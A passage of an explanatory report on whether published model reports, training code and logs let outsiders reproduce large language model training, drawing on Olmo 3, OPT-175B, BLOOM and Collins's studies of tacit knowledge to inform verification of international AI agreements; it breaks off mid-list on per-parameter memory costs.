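# Whether open model reports and public training code let outsiders reproduce frontier AI training

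## What it takes to train a large language model, and what developers publish about it

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes each prediction using a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train the model by feeding it trillions of tokens and slightly adjusting the parameters after every batch to improve its predictions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models, and only a handful of companies build them.

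Some developers keep almost everything about training private. Others publish a technical report describing how they built a model and how it performs, and a few also release the training data, code and logs. How much an outsider can do with this material matters for proposed international AI treaties, because several of the proposals assume that few people have the skill to train a powerful model.

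### The stages of a training project

Olmo 3, a family of models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a convenient example because *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole project stage by stage. The larger of the two model sizes has 32 billion parameters ("32B").

Training a large language model starts with data. Ai2 collected web pages, code and academic PDFs, removed duplicates, and ended up with 9 trillion cleaned tokens, from which it drew a training mix of about 6 trillion. Much of this work is engineering, since ordinary software cannot find duplicates across trillions of tokens in reasonable time. Developers must also judge which text should make up a larger share of the mix and which text the model should see more than once.

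Testing every idea at full size would take too much compute, so teams test their ideas on small models. Ai2 developed its recipe on models of 7B parameters or smaller, and many of its data experiments used no more than 1B parameters and 100 billion tokens. Models that small often do no better than chance on mathematics or coding questions, so their scores can't be used to tell good data from bad. The team therefore measured the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. This number can improve long before the model starts getting questions right. The work requires an experimental scientist's skill in separating signal from noise and guessing which results will hold up at larger scale. Many results do not, according to industry practitioners cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026).

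Pretraining is the long, expensive run. For the 32B model, it took about nine and a half days on 512 H100s (an Nvidia data-center chip) and another 35 days on 1,024. A model of this size and the working data needed to train it do not fit on one chip, so engineers split the run across many chips, which is called parallelism. They also have to keep the chips busy and restart the run after crashes. This work requires specialists in distributed computing, and published papers tend to leave out its worst parts. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, an account of training a 3B model on 11 trillion tokens, mentions late-night debugging, loss spikes (sudden rises in training error that may pass or ruin the run) and a parallelism bug that damaged the training unnoticed.

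Midtraining follows, using much less but richer data. Ai2 used 100 billion tokens heavy in mathematics, code and question answering, ran this stage twice in parallel and merged the two resulting models. It then trained on another 100 billion tokens containing many long documents, so that the model could handle inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens. All of this took two or three days of computing. The hard part is choosing the data, which requires knowing what the model will need for the later stages.

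The training described so far produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Ai2 then post-trained the model to follow them, first on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process rewards good attempts. Post-training took about nine days and involved more trial and error than pretraining. For the worked examples alone, the team tried four learning rates (the size of each parameter adjustment) side by side, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. Ettinger and colleagues explain that theory is less developed for post-training, particularly for reinforcement learning, so a team has to find good settings for each base model by experiment.

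Developers evaluate the model throughout this process. They have to build the tests, make sure the test questions have not leaked into the training data, and decide which checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) goes on to the next stage.

The 32B model took about 56 days from start to finish on 1,024 chips, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That figure covers applying a finished recipe but not the research that produced it. An outsider who downloads the recipe avoids much of that research cost, which is a large part of why these releases might matter.

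### How much computing a run needs

The usual measure of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the total number of operations, N is the number of parameters each token uses, and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes 2 operations, a multiplication and an addition. Learning from the error takes another 4, because the program works backward through the same parameters twice, once to trace how the error arose and once to work out how each parameter should change.

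Marin, an open project associated with Stanford University, trained a 32B model on about 6.4 trillion tokens, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). The formula gives 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (6.4 × 10¹²), or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training on that many tokens would take 1,024 H100s about 37 days at 1,960 tokens per second each, the speed Ettinger and colleagues report for their own 32B model.

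Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Only these active parameters count in the formula. A model with 129B parameters, 16B of them active, takes about half as much arithmetic per token as the 32B model, although it is four times as large. It still needs memory for all 129B parameters, so splitting it over chips is no easier. The estimate also ignores the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text, and it covers only a single successful run, without test runs or failures.

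### Levels of release

In 2023 "open source" was a loose term in AI. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023) used it for models whose architecture and weights (nearly all of a model's parameters) anyone could download. Those are enough to use or adapt a model, but outsiders can learn little from them about how to make one. This section distinguishes four levels of openness.

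| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Answers through a website or programming interface, or nothing at all | Weights, data, code and most of the method | GPT-4 |
| Open-weight | Weights and the code to run them | Data, training code and most of the method | Grok 2 |
| Open-weight with a detailed report | Weights, plus an account of the design and the training stages | Data and training code | DeepSeek-V3 |
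| Fully open | Weights, training code, and the data or an exact recipe for rebuilding it; usually logs and checkpoints | Whatever nobody wrote down | Olmo 3, Marin |

The last step is the biggest for someone who wants to train a model. A report may mention that the team filtered web pages for quality, but the code contains the filter and its threshold. Ai2 released the exact tokens it trained on, the larger pool they came from, its software for removing duplicates, training and testing, its logs and its intermediate checkpoints. It also released smaller samples of the data for people with less computing power. Releases this complete are still in the minority. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of pretraining disclosure, classifies 27 of its 41 model entries as open-weight and 14 as open source or reproducible.

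The Open Source Initiative, the body behind the standard definition of open-source software, sets a single threshold for open-source AI. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, from October 2024, requires the parameters, the complete code for training and data processing, and enough information about the data for "a skilled person" to build "a substantially equivalent system". It does not require all of the data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists four classes of data: data that anyone may reshare, public data that may later vanish from the web, data that others can obtain (perhaps for a fee), and data that the developer cannot legally share, such as medical records. Developers must share the resharable data, but a detailed description is enough for the unshareable data. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining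 openness* (2024) noted in the week of the release that this choice was contentious. When volunteers tested models against the definition, the first OLMo, Pythia and three others passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. BLOOM fell short only because of its license, which makes little difference to what an engineer can learn from the model.

So a model whose data is partly private can meet the Open Source Initiative's definition without being fully open in the table's sense. The definition also assumes that a skilled person is available, but a treaty inspector would want to know how many such people exist.

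The European Open Source AI Index, at Radboud University in the Netherlands, grades models on 14 dimensions instead of passing or failing them. Its founders want to expose "open-washing", the practice of advertising a model as open because one of its components is. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) point out in *Rethinking open source generative AI* that the EU's AI Act gives developers a motive to do this, since it regulates open systems differently. The index scores the data for the base model separately from the data for later tuning, because developers often publish only the tuning data. Blankvoort (2026) explains in *Assessing data transparency* that the index accepts any one of four disclosures: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method or the full dataset. A good data score may therefore reflect only a list of sources, which helps copyright holders but isn't enough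 to rebuild a training set.

### Three meanings of "reproduce"

People who say that outsiders can or cannot reproduce a model may have quite different things in mind.

Reproducing a model may mean training again with the same data, code and settings to get nearly the same model. Only a fully open release permits this. Even then, the copy will probably not be exact, and the Open Source Initiative warns that a model's own creators find training hard to replicate reliably.

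Reproducing a model may also mean matching its abilities with one's own training recipe. Olmo 3 comes close to matching Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model whose training data Alibaba has not released. In Ai2's own tests, the improved version, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, scored 80.6 against Qwen's 80.8 on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. It trailed by 83.3 to 90.2 on a coding test and by 57.5 to 67.3 on a test of graduate-level science. Ai2 trained it on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen. Matching a model's abilities requires the original developer to publish only the model's scores, though a good report shortens the search for a recipe that works.

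Reproduction may also mean reaching the current frontier, which is much harder. Qwen 3 32B was not a frontier model when Ai2 came close to matching it. The frontier advances during an outsider's training run, and the companies that define it publish the least. Scher suggests that if those companies kept their methods secret, everyone else would have to rely on the open-source community's knowledge, which would perhaps be several months behind. Rerunning or matching an older model is therefore only indirect evidence that outsiders could reach the frontier.

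### Why treaties depend on the size of the skilled pool

A government that agreed to halt or limit AI development would want to know whether its rivals were cheating. Large data centers are hard to hide, but some research needs little hardware. Scher cites Barnett's finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had needed the capacity of fewer than eight H100s, too little for any known method to detect reliably. Detecting such research would therefore depend on monitoring the people who do it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes interviewing researchers who have worked on restricted topics and monitoring where they work. It would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that Marin's 32B run would exceed. Its precedent for monitoring researchers is the International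 Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 helped keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also includes interviews, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates them as highly feasible within a year.

Such measures work best if a project needs many people, because large groups are bad at keeping secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. They concede that a violator might use a small, well-vetted team, and that automation could shrink the team further. Marin's 32B run gives some idea of how small the team might get. According to Google's blog, one researcher kept the run going all summer while working mostly on other projects. Google was advertising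 the stability of its chips in that post, and the researcher was using software and data that many others had prepared, but a hidden project could use public software and data too.

The measures also require a list of people to watch. The draft treaty includes an estimate of about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, extrapolated conservatively from the 2,708 names on six models' contributor lists, and a guess that the people critical to frontier work number in the hundreds. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and perhaps tens of millions have some basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher estimates the relevant population at thousands or tens of thousands, and adds that a covert project would need only computing power once AI systems can do the research themselves. An intelligence service could plausibly follow a few hundred people and notice if twenty of them disappeared,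 but it could not follow every competent engineer who might learn to train large models from Ai2's code and logs. Contributor lists and conference attendance do not show how many such engineers there are. That number depends on how much of the necessary knowledge is codified, so that an outsider can learn it from text, code and data, and how much is tacit, meaning that the people who have it have not written it down or cannot.

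## The TEA laser: why written instructions were not enough

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing know-how inside organisations, applies this idea to technical teams, whose members remember why they chose a design and what went wrong last time but rarely write it down. Harry Collins, a British sociologist, tested Polanyi's idea by watching scientists try to copy one another's work.

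### Copying the laser

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser. Laboratories around the world were trying to get more power from gas lasers by raising the gas pressure. The electric discharge that drives the laser has to spread evenly through the gas, but at higher pressures it tends to collapse into an arc. The Canadians used pulses too short for an arc to form and sent the discharge across the laser's axis. The equipment for their "transversely excited atmospheric pressure" laser, or TEA laser, cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

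For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He found the laboratories in the summer of 1971 by asking each one for the names of others. He then sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and citations, but found no others. He later interviewed scientists at the five North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain. The laser suited his purpose because it was easy to tell whether one worked.

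Several of the scientists Collins spoke to had tried to build a TEA laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had got one to work. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff. Scientists often went home after a visit, failed and called again. They also had to learn from someone who had built a working laser. Two scientists described failing to learn from someone who had "all the particulars" but had never made the laser work. One British laboratory bought a commercial model after its own attempt failed. Another group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to operate and gave up.

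This was partly due to secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains "enough to show that you've done it", but never enough for anyone else to do it. Scientists who felt they were competing answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

But the builders also did not know everything that made their own lasers work. One laser's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which everyone had thought insignificant. In another case, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found them impossible to make and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both kinds worked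 perfectly well.

Collins admitted that he had picked a case likely to favour his thesis. The field was new, so few people had learned its skills as students, and it was experimental, so much of the skill was visible in the apparatus. He also mentioned a recent article that gave far more detail than usual, including scale drawings, coordinates and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory was trying to build a laser from it, and had begun by phoning the authors to check the tolerances. Collins did not yet know whether the attempt would succeed, so his study does not settle the case in it that most resembles a fully open model release.

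### Measuring sapphire

Decades later Collins studied the measurement of sapphire's quality factor, or Q, which is much easier to describe than a laser. A material with a high Q rings for a long time when struck, and physicists planning gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made from such a material. For about 20 years a group at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire, while groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow could not get above about 50 million. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how the Glasgow group passed 100 million in June 1999. The group had needed a week in Moscow and two week-long visits from a Russian physicist to do it.

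The method is to hang a small sapphire cylinder from a loop of thread in a vacuum, set it ringing and time how quickly the vibration dies away. Any friction in the thread or its clamp lowers the reading. The Russians had published a book saying that a film of fat, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touches the crystal. Words could not convey how much fat to use, and the visiting physicist sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose. He used fine Chinese silk where the Glasgow group had used steel piano wire. He also made his exploratory runs in a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time, and kept the best vacuum for the final measurement. The Glasgow physicists said that, most of all, they had learned patience. If several runs in a morning gave the same low reading, they had been tempted to accept it, while he would go on making tiny adjustments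 for days.

Here the crucial detail about fat was already in print, but readers still could not tell how much care it needed or how long to persist before concluding that the Russians were wrong. As a simple remedy, Collins proposed that experimenters report how many months and failed runs a result had taken, and how many runs a new sample still takes. Hugging Face's account of its late-night debugging gives readers some of this information about training a model. The result could also be replicated without personal contact. An Australian group reported briefly that it had done so, using tungsten wire.

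### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins's 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* sorts tacit knowledge by what keeps people from writing it down. In *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, Pinch (2013) calls the book arguably Collins's most complete statement of the idea.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but haven't. They may be keeping it secret, they may not realise the reader lacks it, or they may not have noticed it themselves. The transformer's inductance is one example. Another is the reason a training team chose an odd-looking setting, if the reason was a failed run that nobody reported.

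*Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the body, as in riding a bicycle. One Glasgow physicist could tell by eye whether a crystal carried enough grease. Training a model involves no comparable manual skill. The closest equivalent may be an engineer's ability to see at a glance that a loss curve, which plots training error over time, looks wrong.

*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part, much as they learn a language. Taber's (2013) review of the book explains that Collins locates this knowledge in society and that individuals draw on it. In model training, this includes knowing which published results to believe, since many findings from small models fail at larger scale. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports Collins and Thorne's 2026 argument that scientists learn which papers to take seriously from conversation within small, closed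 groups of experts.

A developer can supply missing relational knowledge by publishing more. Collective knowledge is harder to publish, but an outsider may be able to learn it by joining a project that works publicly.

### Can a skill die out?

A skill that passes only from person to person can disappear when people stop practising it. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued this about nuclear weapons in a 1995 article, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines*. They suggested that after perhaps two generations without designing or producing weapons, a country might have all the documents and still have to reinvent the bomb.

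Their first evidence was the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The physicist Eugene Wigner had warned a colleague not to join, because designing the bomb would be too easy once the plutonium was available. The first plan called for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had not foreseen.

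Earlier efforts to copy the atomic bomb also suggested that written instructions were not enough. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description and diagram of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet team still took four years to build its version, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain took five years, even with scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. Designers insisted that computer simulations could not replace judgement, and *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* estimates that the United States had a few dozen fully experienced designers at most.

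The main objection is that the Soviet Union, France and China all built a bomb without extensive personal contact with earlier designers, and the first test by each new nuclear state seems to have worked. The long schedules are also weak evidence of missing skill, because these countries had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi admitted that they could not tell how long the design work alone would have taken. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources, as Nautilus recounts in *How three students designed an atomic bomb*. They produced a design, but nobody built the bomb, and most of the trouble at Los Alamos had been in building one.

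MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves made three concessions. Knowing that a bomb is possible encourages and focuses later efforts, related industries can supply some of the skill, and a crude weapon might need much less of it. In the end they compared tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a project without necessarily stopping it. All three concessions apply at least as strongly to AI, because everyone knows that large language models work, many companies employ people with related skills, and a model somewhat behind the frontier can still be very useful.

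### How far the theory fits software

MacKenzie and Spinardi call codified knowledge "explicit", and their definition, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, includes computer files as an example. Training code fits this definition very well. It is the procedure itself, whereas a diagram only describes a laser, so a copy of the code contains even the details whose importance its writers never noticed. The right inductance was a detail of this kind in the TEA laser, and the written instructions did not convey it.

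This advantage shrinks as soon as the outsider changes something. Someone with fewer chips, different data or a larger model has to decide which settings to adjust, and the code may not include the original team's reasons for choosing those settings. Ide (2026) makes the general point in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* that people usually need tacit knowledge to interpret written instructions and adapt them to real conditions.

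Software also makes many mistakes easier to find. The group whose copied laser failed didn't know why. A training program can record the loss at every step, so an outsider with the original logs can compare the two loss curves and see where they diverge. This comparison doesn't catch every mistake, as Hugging Face's unnoticed parallelism bug shows.

Nuclear weapons designers had software too, but they still relied on judgement because a simulation only approximates an explosion. A training run is not a simulation, so it doesn't have this problem, but small experiments are still an imperfect guide to the full-size run. The Russian physicist's quick runs were likewise an imperfect guide to the final measurement in his best vacuum. In both cases someone has to judge which quick trials are worth doing and how far to trust them.

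The final run is also too expensive to repeat for practice. If the loss jumps three weeks into such a run, engineers have to decide whether to wait, return to an earlier checkpoint or change a setting, and few people have faced that decision often. A newcomer would also struggle to learn from code how to coordinate a large team. These parts of the work do resemble a craft, though better records could help. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) proposes using language models to infer an expert's unstated reasoning from examples of the expert's decisions. A detailed training log contains many such examples.

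Experts disagree about how much frontier AI knowledge is tacit. Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, call it "highly tacit and fast-moving". They assume this, citing a 2015 source that predates large language models. They do find that companies became 8 to 13 percent more productive after hiring people trained by leading AI scientists. This is consistent with valuable knowledge moving with people, but such hires may also simply be very able or well connected.

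By contrast, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, hosted by Jordan Schneider, discussed how the "secret sauce" of frontier training spreads from the top labs into newsletters. It also covered why closed models would probably always stay ahead of open ones, so even people who see secrets leaking may expect a lasting gap.

Both views could be right, because secrets can leak through people as well as through text. A method that reaches a rival when an engineer changes jobs has spread quickly without becoming any easier for a stranger to learn. If it appears in a newsletter with working code, many more people can use it. Attempts to copy actual models are better evidence than the general theory, and four questions are worth asking about each one:

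1. What was missing from the published text?
2. How did the outsiders find it out?
3. Did they need contact with insiders?
4. What did it cost them?

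## Copying GPT-3 from a paper without code: OPT-175B and BLOOM

OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Attempts to copy it are still useful to study because OpenAI published a detailed paper but not the code, data or weights, and two groups that built models of the same size kept public diaries of the work. The attempts are now dated, since current models are far more capable and even Marin's 32B run used about four times as much computing as GPT-3.

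### What OpenAI published

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes eight models of similar design, from 125 million parameters up to GPT-3's 175 billion. It lists each model's number of layers, width, learning rate and batch size (how many tokens the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters). GPT-3 had 96 layers and a learning rate of 0.6 × 10⁻⁴, and it trained on 300 billion tokens. The usual formula for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹), or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3 used the design of OpenAI's earlier GPT-2, except that some layers compared each token only with nearby ones.

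OpenAI also gave the proportions of the training data. About 60 percent came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 22 percent from pages OpenAI collected by following links, 16 percent from two collections of books, and 3 percent from Wikipedia. OpenAI identified the book collections only as Books1 and Books2, so readers could not get the same books.

OpenAI let customers use GPT-3 over the internet but did not release the weights. Brown and colleagues disclosed that a bug had left some test questions in the training data and that training the model again would have cost too much. But they did not describe any crashes, failed runs or emergency changes to the settings.

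### Meta's attempt

Meta set out in 2021 to match GPT-3 and share the result with researchers. It had already trained a 13B dense model (one in which every token uses all the parameters) and a much larger sparse one. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) describes the new model, OPT-175B. Meta copied GPT-3's 96 layers and its width, but had to assemble its own data from public collections of books, news, web pages and Reddit threads. The data came to about 180 billion tokens, few enough that the model saw much of the text more than once.

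Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, later gave a talk about the project, summarised in *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022). Meta had given five engineers about 1,000 chips for three months. They calculated that training would take 33 days without interruptions, which left two months for design and testing. They spent the first month on about ten false starts. The full-scale training ran from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. *OPT-175B*, a reference page about the run, estimates that the chips were doing useful training for only 52 to 59 percent of that period.

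Hardware failures were one reason. The team used 992 A100s, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. Over two months, it restarted the run by hand at least 35 times and replaced more than 100 machines. Each time, the engineers paused the run, tested for faulty machines, removed them and resumed from the last checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the software also restarted the run more than 70 times.

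The other reason was that the loss sometimes diverged, meaning it rose and did not come back down. The engineers found they could rescue the run by returning to an earlier checkpoint and continuing with a lower learning rate. They still had to work out which checkpoint to use, because the trouble could begin before the loss rose.

A scale factor used in training helped the engineers choose a checkpoint. OPT-175B's weights were in FP16, a 16-bit format that rounds very small numbers to zero. This is a problem for gradients, the numbers that determine how much to adjust each parameter, because many are tiny. The training software therefore multiplies the loss by the scale factor before it computes the gradients, then divides the gradients by the same factor. If the numbers become too large for the format, the software reduces the factor. The engineers noticed that when the loss diverged, the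 factor tended to crash to zero and the outputs of the model's last layer grew sharply. They therefore looked for a checkpoint where the factor was still at least 1 and after which those outputs would shrink.

They also lowered the cap on the size of the gradients from 1.0 to 0.3 early in the run, which helped. They tried a simpler method of adjusting the parameters, but progress stalled and they switched back. Resetting the scale factor rescued the run some of the time. A newer version of Megatron-LM, Nvidia's software for splitting a model over many chips, made the run faster and steadier.

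### What the logbook adds

Meta released its training code and a 114-page logbook along with the paper. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, quotes several logbook entries, including "Letting nodes idle costs $2500/hour so it is strongly discouraged." A node is a machine that holds several chips, and the figure works out to about $2.50 per chip-hour. The pressure to keep the chips busy helps to explain the odd collection of changes in the paper, because the engineers could not stop for a week to study a problem.

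Other entries record routine repairs, such as "Node down - requeue for 12.52a" and "Replaced node-[1,39] in cloud UI". The paper reports how often machines failed, and these entries show how the team responded. Someone noticed the failure, swapped the machine through the cloud provider's website and put the job back in the queue. A newcomer could conclude that a long run needs spare machines and a rota of people on call.

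The logbook also describes a bug in the parallelism code that made some of the early tuning runs worthless. Zhang and colleagues leave this out of their account of the training problems. An engineer who trusted those runs might have chosen settings for the full model from meaningless results.

Even so, readers cannot learn from the logbook which changes were necessary. Testing each change separately would have required many more expensive runs, and according to Teague's notes the team mostly decided by debate. Much like the TEA laser builders who believed that electrodes needed precise machining, the team knew what they had done before the run recovered but not how much of it had mattered.

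They may also have spent weeks on a partly avoidable problem. Zhang said in the talk that not using bfloat16, another 16-bit format, had been an oversight. Bfloat16 stores fewer digits of each number but covers a much wider range, so very small gradients are far less likely to be rounded to zero.

The OPT code fills some of the remaining gaps. Zhang and colleagues call it "the final source of truth" for many details, including any they had failed to mention. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper without code, so its readers could not look up missing details this way.

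### BLOOM

BigScience, an international volunteer project started by the company Hugging Face, trained BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. French state research agencies paid for the computing. Training took about three and a half months in 2022 on 384 A100s. The volunteers used Megatron-LM, as Meta's engineers had, along with Microsoft's DeepSpeed.

BigScience worked in public throughout. *Resources* (2024), a list of public training logbooks, links to the project's chronicles of the BLOOM run and of the previous year's experiments on a 108B model. The list also links to the full specification and the discussions behind it.

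*Lessons learned* describes how the volunteers dealt with loss spikes in their experiments. In one case they halved the learning rate from 6 × 10⁻⁵, the value OpenAI had published for GPT-3, to 3 × 10⁻⁵. This helped, but the run still hit a huge spike after 11,500 steps and took about 2,000 more to recover. Sometimes waiting was enough, but more often a run never recovered from a spike. Some runs got slowly worse without one. Another remedy was to go back to a checkpoint from before the trouble and skip some of the data.

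OPT-175B's peak learning rate was 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, twice that of GPT-3. BigScience's experience suggests that copying OpenAI's number would not have been enough to avoid Meta's trouble. A learning rate that works with one team's data, code and number format may fail with another's.

To keep the final model's training stable, BigScience used bfloat16 and added a normalization step, which keeps numbers within a steady range, just after the layer that converts tokens into numbers. Neither choice appears in OpenAI's table of settings. *Lessons learned* warns that Hugging Face's standard GPT-2 code did not include the extra normalization, so users would need a modified version. Marin later stopped its loss spikes with a different kind of normalization.

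### Who else could do it

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier finished in late 2022, looks at how models like GPT-3 spread. Cottier defined a GPT-3-like model as a dense model that predicts text and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. He studied nine models in detail, seven of which met the definition, and consulted about 30 experts, more than half of whom had worked on large language models.

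DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. Meta was the first group to set out to copy GPT-3 and succeed, by Cottier's standard, 23 months after the paper. Cottier knew of only one other group with the same aim, an independent research collective called EleutherAI, which got as far as a 20B model. In the meantime, several companies built models similar to GPT-3 without trying to copy it exactly.

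Cottier argues that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, but didn't know that such a model would be worth building until they saw GPT-3's results. This resembles MacKenzie and Spinardi's point that knowing a bomb is possible encourages later efforts. He concludes that the main obstacle for most other groups was the cost of computing, followed by the difficulty of finding people with the right experience.

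| Cottier's estimates (90 percent ranges in brackets) | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including trials | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The price fell mainly because chips improved. Cottier's figure of 11 people for OPT-175B includes those who tested the model, which may be why it is higher than Zhang's figure of five engineers.

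Cottier also estimated how far money could make up for a lack of skill. With about $2 million for computing, a group could have made hardly any mistakes, so it would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven AI labs had. With about $10 million, it could have managed with around four people who had two years' experience between them of training models with at least a billion parameters. If he is right, many groups in 2022 could have found such a team but not paid for the computing.

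Published research lowered the cost further. In March 2022 DeepMind reported that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier calculated that a model with about 15 billion parameters could match GPT-3 if it trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens. This would take 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what GPT-3 took. A model that small is also much easier to split across chips.

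Cottier also estimated that publishing all the settings saves a copier about 8 percent of the computing, and that the lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only two weeks. These are guesses with wide ranges, but the difference between the two delays makes sense because experienced engineers can write the missing code themselves. Publishing the code therefore helps newcomers most, and they are the people who would enlarge the pool of skilled engineers.

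Cottier ranked incremental research as the main way groups obtained a GPT-3-like model before OPT-175B. He defined this as changing an existing method slightly to get a comparable or better model, and he counted nine cases. After Meta shared OPT-175B's weights with approved researchers, open publication became the main route, since far more groups could download a model than train one. He ranked publicity about GPT-3 as the factor that most encouraged new projects, ahead of donated computing and open-source training tools.

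Cottier was 85 percent confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model of the first two years came from an AI company with more than $10 million or from a partnership with one. That fits his view that money was the main barrier, but rich companies also employ most of the experienced people, so the pattern could also mean that expertise was the main barrier. He left out leaks and espionage, which he thought had played no part. Zhang and colleagues mention no help from OpenAI, but this is weak evidence that Meta had none, because engineers move between companies and talk to one another.

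### How close the copies came

In Meta's own tests, which gave no worked examples in the prompt, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 language tasks. It did worse on three, and both families of models gave erratic results on the other three. Cottier put its average accuracy about 2 percent below GPT-3's, which only just met his standard for a successful copy. Practitioners complained that it was much worse than GPT-3 in use, and Cottier later wrote that if he were starting again he would probably not count it as a success.

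Some of the complaints may have been unfair to Meta. OpenAI had kept improving the GPT-3 it offered to customers, so people in 2022 were comparing OPT-175B with a better model than the one in the 2020 paper. The test scores are also hard to compare. On one reading test, Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce OpenAI's published score even when they ran OpenAI's own model, so the two teams had probably tested their models differently.

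If OPT-175B really was worse, the data is a likely cause, since the two models were the same size and trained on about the same number of tokens. Meta relied heavily on unmoderated Reddit discussions. It also dropped parts of the Pile, a public text collection, partly because they seemed to make a 1.3B test model unstable. Zhang and colleagues suspected that Google's PaLM scored higher because its data was better and more varied. But the many interruptions and learning rate changes could also have done some harm, and nobody ran experiments to separate these causes.

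BLOOM is a poorer test of how well outsiders could copy GPT-3, because its makers wanted a multilingual model. Cottier classed it as similar to GPT-3 but not a replica. In November 2022, two and a half years after OpenAI's paper, he was 90 percent confident that nobody had yet released an immediately downloadable model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

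## Public training codebases and the parallelism methods they contain

Cottier estimates that EleutherAI lost about two months because nobody had published suitable code for training a model like GPT-3. Newcomers can now download several complete training systems for free, and much of their code deals with parallelism.

### Why one chip is not enough

Engineers usually train in mixed precision, which means that the chips do most of the arithmetic on 16-bit numbers but keep 32-bit copies where rounding errors would add up. The usual rule for turning gradients into adjustments is called Adam. It keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of the gradient's square. Each parameter then takes up 16 bytes:

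- 2 bytes for the 16-bit parameter
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a 32-bit "master" copy of the parameter
- 8 bytes for Adam's two averages

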